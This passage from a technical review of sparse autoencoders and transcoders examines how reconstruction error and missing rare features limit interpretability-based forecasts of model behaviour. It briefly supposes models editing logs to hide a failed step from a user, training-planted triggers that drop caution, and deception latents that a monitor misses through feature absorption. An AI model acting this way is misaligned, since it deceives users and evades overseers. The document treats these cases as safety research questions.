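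Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a related conclusion by studying what neurons output instead of what activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* reports that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, and that its output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both when the prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it concerns John the Evangelist. From its inputs alone, this neuron looks like an arbitrary mixture. The automated description of when it activates doesn't mention "John", so anyone relying on that description would get the neuron's effect wrong.

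The same study found that changing a fact in the model usually requires changing many neurons, although these tend to represent concepts related to the fact. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Together with Arora and colleagues' finding that neurons are as sparse as SAE latents, these results make a fair case that a good part of the reconstruction error is an artefact of dictionaries. Neurons may still not be enough, because they cover the MLP layers but not attention, for which Balsam expects researchers to need another tool.

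Nanda's main objection would apply even if every neuron had a clear label. He argues that understanding part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture. In a deliberately absurd example, a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a plan to take over the world whenever it is active together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL, a small model by present standards, has 307,200 neurons and therefore about 47 billion pairs, too many to label one at a time. An SAE's latents have the same problem. Changing the units of the explanation can remove the reconstruction error altogether without showing what familiar units will do in a combination that no one has examined.

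## How much the unexplained part affects what the model does

Even a small reconstruction error might contain the information that determines a model's output, while most of a large one might have no effect. The direct way to measure an error's effect is to remove it and see how the model's predictions change.

### Putting the reconstruction into the model

In a substitution test, researchers replace each activation $\mathbf{x}$ at the layer they are studying with $\mathrm{Sae}(\mathbf{x})$ and let the later layers compute as usual. They then compare the model's loss with and without the substitution. The loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss is better.

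Many papers report the share of loss recovered, which sets the damage from the substitution against the damage from deleting the activation altogether:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{deleted}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{deleted}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

Suppose the loss is 2.0 for the untouched model, 2.5 with the reconstruction and 12 with the activation deleted. The score is then 9.5/10, or 95%, even though a rise of 0.5 in the loss means that the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token has fallen by 39%. The score is high because deleting a whole layer's activation raises the loss so much that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison.

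In 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a more informative scale, the amount of training compute that would produce the same loss. They replaced GPT-4's activations at a single layer with reconstructions from a 16-million-latent SAE, one of the largest of its time. The loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the figure is mainly of historical interest.

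Engels and colleagues adapted the test to compare linear and nonlinear error. For SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, they inserted the reconstruction plus either the linear or the nonlinear error and measured how much of the rise in loss went away. Each kind of error removed about as much as its size would suggest, with perhaps slightly more for the linear error, so both affect the model's output. Since the nonlinear error hardly shrinks as dictionaries grow, much of the rise in loss would probably persist in far larger SAEs.

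### Whether SAE errors do unusual damage

A rise in loss is hard to judge without something to compare it with. In March 2024 Wes Gurnee compared SAE errors in GPT-2 small, an early language model, with random errors of the same size. For each activation, Gurnee picked a random point exactly as far away as the SAE's reconstruction and substituted that instead. The main measure was the KL divergence between the model's original next-token probabilities $P$ and the probabilities $Q$ after the substitution:

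$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_v P(v)\,\ln\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The loss depends only on the probability of the token that came next, so it can stay the same while the probabilities of the other tokens change completely. The KL divergence is zero only if no probability changes.

On this measure, the reconstructions changed the predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. Gurnee called the errors pathological. The gap varied widely between tokens, with many reconstructions no worse than the random points and many others far worse.

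But random points may be too easy a comparison. Real activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others, whereas a random direction is spread evenly over all of them. Much of a random change therefore goes into directions that the later layers barely use. In examples from GPT-2 small, Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024) found that the output hardly changed until a random perturbation had turned a real activation by about 40 degrees. They called this flat region an activation plateau. Artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution had no such plateau. Moving an activation towards another real activation had more effect than moving it towards a random one, but they left SAEs to later work.

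Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in that second comparison. Moving from one activation towards another subtracts part of the original, and the subtraction does damage of its own. They therefore took the difference between two activations that both came from other text:

$$\mathbf{x}_1 - \mathbf{x}_2 \approx \sum_i \big[f_i(\mathbf{x}_1) - f_i(\mathbf{x}_2)\big]\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

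Here $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $\mathbf{d}_i$ is its direction, so the change is a mixture of real features if the linear representation hypothesis holds. A second version used artificial activations with the same average and covariance as real ones. Lee and Heimersheim reproduced Gurnee's result with random directions, but either mixture caused damage that was generally much closer to that of the SAE errors, and nearly equal to it at layer 6.

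Engels and colleagues describe this as the effect disappearing, which slightly overstates the result, because the gap still varied considerably between layers. The better baseline also gives reason for concern, since it shows that an SAE's error disturbs the model about as much as an equally long change made of features from unrelated text. Such errors are not uniquely harmful, but their effect on the model is far from negligible.

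### Error nodes in feature circuits

Substitution tests treat the error as a whole. Researchers who trace a circuit through the model to explain one particular behaviour also need a way to include what their dictionary missed. In their 2024 work on sparse feature circuits, Samuel Marks and colleagues wrote every activation as a sum of latents plus the error, and treated the error as one more component of the circuit. Researchers can measure how such an error node affects later components, but the node has no label.

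*What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a report from an AI Safety Camp project, describes the method and repeats part of it on Gemma 2 2B. The task was to choose the right verb after phrases like "The girls that the assistants hate", where the verb has to agree with "girls". To find out how much a node matters, researchers run the model on this phrase and on a version with a singular subject, copy the node's value from one run into the other, and see how far the model's preference shifts from "go" towards "goes". In practice a gradient gives a cheaper estimate. The nodes with large effects form the circuit $C$, which researchers then score for faithfulness:

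$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the model's preference for the correct verb. It is measured in three cases: in the full model $M$, with everything outside the circuit set to its average value, and with every node set to its average value. A circuit that does as well as the full model scores 1.

Removing the error nodes of the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, stopped the circuit from working. Removing those of the MLP and attention outputs did much less harm. One residual-stream error node, at layer 17, fed directly into a latent for plural subjects at layer 18, the most important latent in the circuit up to that point. Restoring a small group of latents in the later middle layers brought performance back completely.

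They suggest that the error holds partly computed features, which a later layer turns into features that its own SAE can detect. But an error node also cancels any mistakes the SAE introduced, in addition to containing what the SAE missed. Deleting the node lets those mistakes through, which could also explain the result. The restoration experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and the project's attempts to read information out of the error with probes were inconclusive.

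The same experiment showed that average faithfulness can be misleading. One circuit of about a thousand nodes averaged 0.83 over some 50,000 prompts. When the full model has almost no preference between the verbs, the score's denominator can be close to zero, and a few enormous scores distort the average. On the 16,433 prompts where the model was confident, the average fell to 0.53. Few of these prompts scored near that average, because the circuit worked well on about half of them and failed almost completely on the rest.

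### Running the model on explanations alone

A stricter test replaces most of the model and checks whether it still gives the same answers. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) did this with transcoders. These resemble SAEs but predict an MLP block's output from its input, so they can replace the block. In the cross-layer version, each latent can also contribute to the outputs of all later blocks. Replacing the MLP blocks with these transcoders gives a replacement model, which keeps the original's attention layers.

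For an 18-layer research model, the largest transcoder had 10 million latents and an average normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%, but the replacement model built with it picked the same most likely next token as the original on only 50% of the test prompts. The researchers had chosen prompts that the original answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so that easy tokens wouldn't inflate the score. The two models disagreed this often partly because errors compound, as each layer receives slightly wrong inputs and passes on worse ones.

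To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the error back at every layer and hold the attention patterns fixed, so the corrected model reproduces the original's output exactly. They draw the corrected model's computation as an attribution graph, in which arrows show how strongly each active latent influences other latents and the output. Error nodes have arrows going out but none coming in, so the graph doesn't show what caused the errors.

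This exact match doesn't help with forecasting. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the corrected model matches the original only on the input used to compute the errors. Computing them requires running the original model on that input, which already reveals its next token. For a prompt that nobody has run, a forecaster has only the uncorrected replacement model.

An exact match also doesn't guarantee that both models work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues changed the activations in both and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably in later layers. The influence of one latent on another in the graph predicted fairly well the effect of switching off the first in the original model, with a rank correlation of 0.72.

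In one case, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a prompt, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, that asked for a macro to search for passwords. The graph contained latents related to refusal, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. They point out that the prompt was unlike typical text, which probably made it harder for the transcoder to handle.

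Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku and judged that they gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. Even the successes explained only a small part of the computation. In one case, latents for a rhyming word were active before the model began the line that would end with that word. The researchers found such latents in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked a latent for the planned word. A forecaster can't treat missing latents as evidence that the model didn't plan until someone has determined which explanation is correct.

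### Replacement models in 2026

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Completeness is the average share of each node's direct input that comes from something other than an error node, with more weight given to nodes that matter more for the output. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the words of the prompt rather than to error nodes.

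In a simple example, an output gets 90% of its input from one latent and 10% from an error node, and that latent gets 80% of its input from the prompt and 20% from another error node. The completeness score is between 0.8 and 0.9, but the replacement score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The gap widens with more steps, so with five steps at 90% each, the replacement score falls to 0.59 while the completeness score stays at 0.9.

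| Replacement model | Original model | Variance unexplained | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLT-Forge | GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B | about 20–30% | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, JumpReLU | Qwen3-8B-Base | 32% | 0.897 | 0.589 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, per-layer TopK | Qwen3-8B-Base | 28% | 0.894 | 0.577 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, Cross-Layer TopK | Qwen3-8B-Base | 27% | 0.902 | 0.617 |

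The figures in the first row come from *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders, and apply to two small models. The others come from *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Its method fixes the total number of active latents per token across the model and learns during training how to divide them among the layers. A transcoder that gives each layer the same number of latents leaves over 40% of the variance unexplained in the middle layers, which are the hardest. Even with the paper's best method, about 38% of the influence on the output starts from error nodes.

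Larger transcoders would help, but slowly. Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the number of latents reduces the unexplained variance by about 11%. If that trend continued, halving the unexplained variance would take roughly 76 times as many latents, although they tested only a fourfold range of latent counts. Less unexplained variance also doesn't always mean a better graph. In their results, the JumpReLU version leaves more variance unexplained than the per-layer TopK version but has a higher replacement score, which they attribute to its having more active latents.

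*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a model with 0.6 billion parameters, with transcoders in place, chose the same next token as the original 98.7% of the time. But its prompts all concerned one narrow kind of task, whereas Ameisen and colleagues used varied text and left out the easy tokens, so the rise from 50% to 98.7% doesn't measure progress over time. The result does suggest that a replacement model can be reliable within a restricted domain.

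Some of what these graphs leave out never appears as reconstruction error. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer B mainly to a latent for tokens that follow "(b)", which doesn't explain how the model identified 1945 as the right year. The answer depended on attention patterns, which the method takes as given. Graphs that don't explain attention can therefore have a high completeness score and still miss the central step. OpenMOSS, a research group, has produced graphs for the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 that also break attention into interpretable parts. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' latents and circuits, now supports these graphs.

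### Why a small average error can have a large effect

For a small error, calculus shows what determines its effect. Let $f$ be some quantity in the model's output, such as the score it gives to the word "yes". The gradient $\nabla f$ lists how sensitive $f$ is to each entry of the activation, and to first order

$$f(\mathrm{Sae}(\mathbf{x})) - f(\mathbf{x}) \approx -\nabla f(\mathbf{x}) \cdot \mathrm{SaeError}(\mathbf{x})$$

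So the effect depends on the error's direction as well as its length. If an SAE reconstructs the activation (10, 3) as (10, 0), the error is (0, 3), which accounts for 9/109, or about 8%, of the activation's squared length. This error has no effect if $f$ depends only on the first coordinate. But if $f$ is the second coordinate, the reconstruction gives 0 instead of 3, and an explanation based on it misses the behaviour entirely.

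The gradient approximation can fail for larger errors. *Activation plateaus where and how they emerge* reports that as one input's activation is gradually moved towards another's, the output changes little for most of the way and then jumps suddenly. The gradient is close to zero on the flat stretch, so it can't be used to predict the jump. In the verb-agreement circuit, however, gradient estimates for the residual-stream error nodes agreed almost perfectly with the measured effects of changing them.

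An average over tokens adds a separate problem. Let $r(\mathbf{x})$ be the squared error on one token divided by the overall variance of the activations, so that the average of $r$ is the FVU. Since $r$ is never negative, Markov's inequality gives

$$\Pr\big(r(\mathbf{x}) \ge t\big) \le \frac{\mathrm{FVU}}{t}$$

With an FVU of 0.2, at most one token in five can have an error as large as the typical spread of the activations. But one token in a thousand could still have a squared error a hundred times the overall variance, and the FVU doesn't limit what the model does on that token.

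For very rare features, the average is almost useless. Suppose a feature is active on one token in a billion and, when active, is as long as a typical activation. Missing it adds

$$10^{-9} \times 1 = 10^{-9}$$

to the FVU, which would go from 0.2 to 0.200000001. A test on two million tokens, the number Lee and Heimersheim used in their main experiments, has only a 0.2% chance of including even one case. Yet ten trillion tokens of training text would contain about 10,000 cases, possibly enough for the model to have learned the feature. A service that processed a trillion tokens would encounter it about a thousand times, and on each occasion it might decide what the model does.

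Measuring the error on every token while the model runs would solve part of this problem. The rare feature would show up as an unusually large error on its own token, which would be a useful warning but wouldn't predict the model's behaviour. The measurement wouldn't flag the (10, 3) example, because an 8% error looks ordinary.

### How much of the error is noise

The error could therefore matter a great deal, but much of it may be noise that doesn't affect later layers. If so, there would be no need to explain all of the variance. The activation plateaus give this some support, as do end-to-end SAEs, which researchers train to preserve the model's output instead of the activation itself. Lee and Heimersheim note that these SAEs generally have large reconstruction errors but change the model's predictions little.

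Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. They kept only the most active neurons in each MLP block of Gemma 3 4B and trained a linear map to correct the result. This left substantially more variance unexplained than transcoders did, but it preserved the model's predictions better. Adding further terms to the correction reduced the unexplained variance without improving the predictions. They conclude that some of what transcoders capture does not affect the model's behaviour. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because the linear map was trained partly to match the model's predictions. Even so, it is good evidence that variance is a poor measure of importance to the model's behaviour.

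What an SAE leaves out may still be important to the model. Engels and colleagues found that restoring either kind of error reduced the loss in proportion to that error's size, which wouldn't happen if most of the error were noise. The two findings are compatible if the error contains both structure that the model uses and structure that it doesn't, in a mix that varies by method.

*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that activations assembled from SAE latents, even with realistic statistics, lacked the plateaus found around real activations, where small changes barely affect the model's output. A model's tolerance for small random changes to real activations may therefore not extend to reconstructions.

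A convincing test would swap each token's error for the error from an unrelated token, rescaled to the same length. If the error is noise, the swap should leave the predictions unchanged, both on average and for the tokens it affects most. This should also hold over whole responses, since changing one early token can change everything after it. Because random text will almost never contain a one-in-a-billion feature, researchers would also need to search deliberately for inputs on which the swap changes the model's behaviour. A failed search would be much better evidence than a low FVU that the error is noise, though it wouldn't prove that no such inputs exist.

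## Features found only in larger dictionaries

Rare features barely affect the reconstruction error, so a better way to find gaps in a dictionary is to pick things the model can describe correctly and check whether each has a latent. Templeton and colleagues did this for Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, using three SAEs trained on the same layer.

| Latents | Dead | Live | One over the number of live latents |
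|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million | one in 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million | one in 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million | one in 12 million |

### Looking up what the model knows

To search for a concept, the researchers gave the model a short prompt, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded the five latents most active on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet described each latent based on the text that activated it. A human rater then judged whether any description identified the concept, or some part of it, as the main thing the latent responds to. A latent for physicists of Feynman's era would have failed, while one for physicists of that era and Feynman in particular would have just passed.

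Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in the largest SAE. The true figure could be somewhat higher, because the search would miss a latent that ranked below the top five on the last token or had a vague label. It could also be somewhat lower, because a rater might accept a latent that matches only part of a concept.

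Templeton and colleagues examined which concepts get a latent, using four families (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) of 100 to 200 concepts each. They chose concepts with one-word names that have few other common meanings, and counted how often each name appeared in text resembling the SAEs' training data. The counts are rough, since a search for the metal "lead" also finds the verb. But elements that appeared often in the text nearly always had a latent, and those that appeared rarely did not.

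In each SAE, a concept became more likely than not to have its own latent at a frequency slightly below one over the number of live latents:

$$p_{1/2} \lesssim \frac{1}{N_{\text{live}}}$$

When the researchers multiplied each frequency by the number of live latents, the curves for the three SAEs nearly coincided. Each curve is S-shaped rather than a step, so some concepts above the threshold have no latent and some below it have one.

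This is roughly what Michaud and colleagues' model predicts for features that are simply on or off. If the larger SAEs had used a growing share of their latents to tile curved features, they should have fallen short of the rule. They still followed it, at least for one-word concepts and over an elevenfold range of live latents.

### The cost of a rarer concept

With 12 million live latents, the threshold is about 8.3 × 10⁻⁸, or one mention every 12 million tokens. A town that the training text mentions once every three million tokens is four times as common as that and probably has a latent, while one mentioned once every hundred million tokens is about eight times too rare.

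For a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens, the rule requires about a billion live latents, 83 times as many as the largest of these SAEs had. If 65% of latents were again dead, the dictionary would need 2.9 billion in total. Gemma 2 2B is a small model whose activations have 2,304 entries, but the encoder and decoder for even a billion latents would contain about 4.6 trillion weights. That is roughly two thousand times as many as the model has.

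The training data has to grow as well. Suppose an SAE must see a feature $k$ times to learn it. A feature with frequency $p$ then takes $T$ tokens of training, where

$$T = \frac{k}{p} \approx k\,N_{\text{live}}$$

Nobody knows $k$, but OpenAI's work on GPT-4 gives an idea of its size. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes training 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens, after which 7% of the latents were dead. That is about 2,700 tokens per live latent, so a concept at the threshold would have come up about 2,700 times. At the same ratio, a billion live latents would need 2.7 trillion tokens.

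The researchers also found that the number of tokens an SAE needs before its training settles grew more slowly than its size, as the number of latents to the power 0.65. Scaling up from 40 billion tokens at that rate gives about 600 billion. But they point out that this trend cannot continue indefinitely, because the training signal per latent would approach zero.

Training an SAE takes compute proportional to the number of latents times the number of tokens, so increasing both 83-fold takes about 7,000 times as much compute. Templeton and colleagues thought they had probably found orders of magnitude fewer features than Claude 3 Sonnet contains, and that finding them all in every layer with existing methods would take much more compute than training the model did. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* estimated that a full map of a frontier model would need billions or even trillions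 of features. Adding latents would also not reduce any part of the error that is a true floor.

The dictionaries available to most researchers are far smaller. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs for Qwen3-1.7B with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. If the same rule applies to these SAEs, the larger dictionary would have features only for concepts that appear at least once in about 65,000 tokens.

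The rule may not apply generally, since it is based on nouns in one layer of one model. A forecaster cares more about behaviour such as hiding a failed step from a user, which has no single name whose occurrences can be counted. Nobody has measured whether features for such behaviour follow the same threshold.

### New latents and split latents

Some of the extra latents in a larger dictionary represent concepts the smaller one lacked, while others divide up concepts it already had, which researchers call feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues found both kinds near the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. The two larger SAEs had a group of earthquake latents with no counterpart in the smallest. San Francisco had one latent in the smallest SAE, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The number of live latents also grew about elevenfold from the smallest SAE to the largest, so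 San Francisco's share of the dictionary stayed roughly the same.

A few examples can't show how common each case is. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) devised a test called stitching, in which they added latents from a larger SAE one at a time to a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. If the error fell, the latent carried information that the smaller SAE lacked, and if it rose, the combined SAE represented the same information twice.

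The result depended mostly on how closely the latent's direction matched that of its nearest neighbour in the smaller SAE. For GPT-2 small, latents with a cosine similarity below 0.7 tended to help, so Leask and colleagues used that as the threshold. By this measure, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one SAE were new compared with an SAE half its size, and the other 879 were versions of latents the smaller one already had.

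One of the new latents was for the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the smaller SAE's squared error was 0.59 higher than when it was inactive, while the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher. On average, the other new latents showed a similar pattern. The smaller SAE was therefore missing information at identifiable places in the text.

Some of the 879 resembled several latents in the smaller SAE at once, which suggested they were combinations, like the nine coloured shapes in Lewis Smith's example. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, or "meta-SAE", on the 49,152 directions of a larger GPT-2 dictionary to separate such combinations into parts. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four for each direction. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into pieces for science, famous people, German things, space, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the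 pieces, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features. They tested only GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries of at most about 98,000 latents, but Templeton and colleagues' examples suggest the same is true of much larger dictionaries. A forecaster therefore can't measure how much of the model a dictionary covers by its number of latents.

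Splitting can also make a warning less reliable. In a related problem called feature absorption, a narrow latent takes over some of the cases that belong to a broader one, which then stays inactive on them. For example, if a larger dictionary has a separate latent for deception about test results, the general deception latent that a forecaster monitors might not respond to that case. When substituting SAE reconstructions for attention outputs, He and colleagues found that their 65,000-latent SAEs preserved the model's performance less consistently across layers than their 16,000-latent ones. They suspect that splitting and absorption are the cause.

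*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared latents from image models with concepts that people marked in the pictures. For one common type of SAE, the match was best at 512 latents and got worse in larger dictionaries.

### Features that may stay out of reach

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for July 2024, Olah argued that the vast majority of features may still be missing. The largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had latents for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but the model also had information about small coffee shops and could answer questions about which streets intersect. Olah estimated that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks, which implies at least a hundred times as many features, each much rarer than those already found. Claude could also identify Olah, though the researchers were far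 from finding a latent for him. Features for memorized passages could be even rarer and more numerous.

Olah compared dictionary learning to a telescope that shows only the brightest stars. Better telescopes reveal fainter stars, but features below some frequency may be impossible to find without a major advance.

The model's knowledge of a coffee shop doesn't show that it has a separate feature for that shop, because it could represent the shop as a combination of more general properties. Olah counts things the model knows, which would overestimate the number of missing features if most of those things have no feature of their own.

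Olah left open whether some form of dictionary learning could be orders of magnitude more efficient. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues partly answered this in October 2026, in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*. An ordinary SAE learns about a feature only from tokens where it is present, so the average correction to the latent's direction is proportional to the feature's frequency. Their method, BeFOND, divides out the frequency. They prove that rare and common features then learn at the same rate if the inferred activations stay fixed and their statistics match the ones the model assumes.

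BeFOND also has no encoder. It works out each token's active latents over several steps, as overlapping latents compete to account for the same evidence. On artificial data with 16,384 known features, it detected the rarest quarter of them better than the other SAEs tested. On Gemma 2 2B, Vafaii and colleagues chose the single most useful latent for each of 113 classification tasks. On these tasks, BeFOND with about 524,000 latents matched the published Gemma Scope SAE after training on about 6 million tokens, compared with 8 billion for Gemma Scope.

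This impressive result doesn't yet settle Olah's question. The classification tasks test concepts that people had already thought to label, and going from 16,000 to 524,000 latents raised BeFOND's accuracy only from 77.1% to 78.9%. The data savings are also limited. A better learning rule can reduce $k$ in the formula $T = k/p$, but a method can't learn from examples missing from its data, and six million tokens will almost never include a one-in-a-billion concept. Even if BeFOND reduced $k$ from thousands to ten, a billion-latent dictionary would still need about ten billion tokens, and BeFOND takes more compute per token than an ordinary SAE.

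### Building a rare concept from common ones

Templeton and colleagues point out that a concept without its own latent can still be present in the reconstruction. An SAE with no latent for New York City might have one for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State, which together would identify the city. By this reasoning, the explanation could still include the London boroughs that lack their own latents.

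How well this works depends on the geometry. Suppose the model does have a direction for a rare concept, and the dictionary has two related latents at right angles to each other, with cosine similarities of 0.6 and 0.5 to that direction. The best combination of the two recovers

$$0.6^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.61$$

of the direction's squared length. The other 39% stays in the reconstruction error, and it includes whatever separates this concept from others that share both properties.

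The meta-SAE gives a rough idea of the figure in practice. It rebuilt each latent of a large dictionary from about four broader pieces, which explained 55% of the variance in the latents' directions. Using more pieces per latent would have raised that percentage but made the explanations longer. Features too rare for any current dictionary to capture might also be easier or harder to break down than the ones it was tested on.

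A combination can also be harder to detect than a single latent. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) tried to pick out concepts in images and Yelp reviews by requiring several latents to be active at once. Each added latent ruled out some false matches but could also rule out true ones. In the sparsest SAEs, detection usually got worse as more latents were required. At intermediate sparsity, it improved at first and then declined.

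The main problem for forecasting is that a combination of general latents can identify a thing without showing what the model does with it. Suppose something in training caused a model to drop its usual caution whenever a user mentions one obscure software product. Latents for "brand name" and "software" would describe the mention accurately but give no sign of the change. Such combinations are good enough for predicting behaviour that follows from general properties, as when a model treats one town much like any other, but not behaviour tied to a particular thing.

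The same distinction partly weakens Olah's argument. Most of the missing features are presumably trivia, and a forecaster loses little by not having a latent for a coffee shop. Deceit, flattery and the wish to avoid blame are common subjects in human writing, so a large dictionary should include features for them despite the frequency threshold. The serious omissions are features for narrow triggers with unusual effects, which a forecaster can't tell from the trivia by rarity alone.

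### Dictionaries for a single domain

Whether a concept gets a latent may depend on how often it appears in the SAE's training text rather than in the model's. Templeton and colleagues couldn't separate the two frequencies, because they trained their SAEs on text much like the model's own training data. The SAEs' training text left out conversations in the format Claude normally uses. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites an experiment in which SAEs trained on ordinary text lacked latents for refusing a request, while SAEs trained on chat data had them. A behaviour can therefore be routine for a deployed model and still be too rare in the SAE's training text to get a latent.

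This suggests that researchers could find rare features with less compute by training the SAE on text where they are common. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs for Gemma 2 on 195,000 medical questions and answers, about 50 million tokens. On medical text, these explained 15 to 20% more of the variance than Gemma Scope SAEs did. One latent corresponded to infectious mononucleosis and another to the sense of taste, while many of the Gemma Scope latents active on the same material corresponded to words like "often", "used" and "get". Less of the remaining error was linearly predictable, as one would expect if the new latents captured features that Gemma Scope missed.

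The comparison favours the medical SAEs, because the test text resembled their training data, which also had a uniform format. But the researchers changed only the SAE, so the medical features must already have been in the model. Training an SAE on text from the relevant domain can therefore recover much of what a general dictionary lacks.

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, showed that an SAE can be specialised to a subject starting from a small set of examples. For physics, they began with 9,200 tokens, used a search tool to find 13.9 million tokens of related text in a large web corpus, and trained an existing SAE for Gemma 2B further on that text. Its latents covered a much larger share of the rare words in physics papers than those of the same SAE trained further on the whole corpus. Text found by keyword search worked well for research papers but poorly for physics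 questions in another style, while text found by searching for similar meaning worked well for both. Training repeatedly on the original examples caused the SAE to fit their format.

Muhamed and colleagues also tried a loss that gives extra weight to the examples an SAE reconstructs worst:

$$\tilde{L}(t) = \frac{1}{t}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t L_i}\right)$$

Here $L_i$ is the loss on example $i$. If four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the ordinary average is 2, but with $t = 2$ the formula gives about 4.3. Training with this loss therefore gives most of the weight to the badly reconstructed example. This training gave broader coverage of rare concepts but less precise control over each one.

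In a practical test, Muhamed and colleagues used a small model trained to tell professors from nurses. It had seen only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could rely on gender instead of profession. Starting from five biographies, they built specialized SAEs and switched off the latents tied to gender. The model's accuracy on the group it handled worst rose by 12.5% compared with using general SAEs. But they knew beforehand that gender was the problem, and they used a balanced set of labelled biographies to choose which latents to switch off.

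The same limit applies to any forecast made this way, because someone has to choose a subject, such as medicine, physics or gender, before the specialized dictionary can show anything about it. Muhamed and colleagues suggest deception as another possible subject, and a company worried about deception or cyberattacks could collect examples and look more closely at them. That would improve forecasts about dangers the company had already thought of, but it would not help with the hypothetical software product, because nobody would think to collect text about it.

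One possible way around this is to use reconstruction error to choose the domain. Researchers could collect the tokens that a general SAE reconstructs worst, from both real use and web text, and train another dictionary on them. The weighted loss already works on this principle, though Muhamed and colleagues used it only within subjects they had picked. This method would still miss a rare feature whose error is ordinary in size, and much of the training could go towards fitting nonlinear error that no dictionary of this kind can express. The feature must also occur at least a few times in the collected text, which for a one-in-a-billion trigger means first running the model on several billion tokens.

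## How unforeseen abilities and behaviours arise

Training a dictionary on better-chosen text helps only if the model already has the relevant feature and the text activates it. Neither is certain for behaviour that nobody has seen. How much a dictionary made beforehand could reveal depends on how the new behaviour arises.

### Three routes to new behaviour

The simplest way for unforeseen behaviour to arise is recombination. The model already uses each of the features involved on ordinary text, but a new situation activates them together in a way that training seldom or never did. For example, a model that can edit log files and has learned to avoid disappointing users might, when left unsupervised, edit a log to hide a failed step. A dictionary could contain a good latent for the ability and another for the tendency without showing that the two would ever act together.

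Behaviour can also depend on features that form only with more training or in a larger model. A dictionary for the earlier model has no latents for these features, although it may contain their precursors. For example, Cammarata's "do it yourself" neuron developed from a detector for "iy".

Finally, a mechanism may already exist in the weights but stay inactive on ordinary data, like those that took over on unfamiliar inputs in an experiment with matching parentheses. An SAE learns from activations, so it cannot capture a mechanism that never activates in its training data. Such a mechanism may remain after an attempt to remove an ability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, notes that "unlearning" applied to a finished model may suppress a behaviour without removing the knowledge behind it. By contrast, when researchers filtered text related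 to biological hazards out of the pretraining data, their models never acquired the knowledge, and later fine-tuning did not easily produce it. An SAE trained on ordinary text could look much the same whether the knowledge was suppressed or never acquired.

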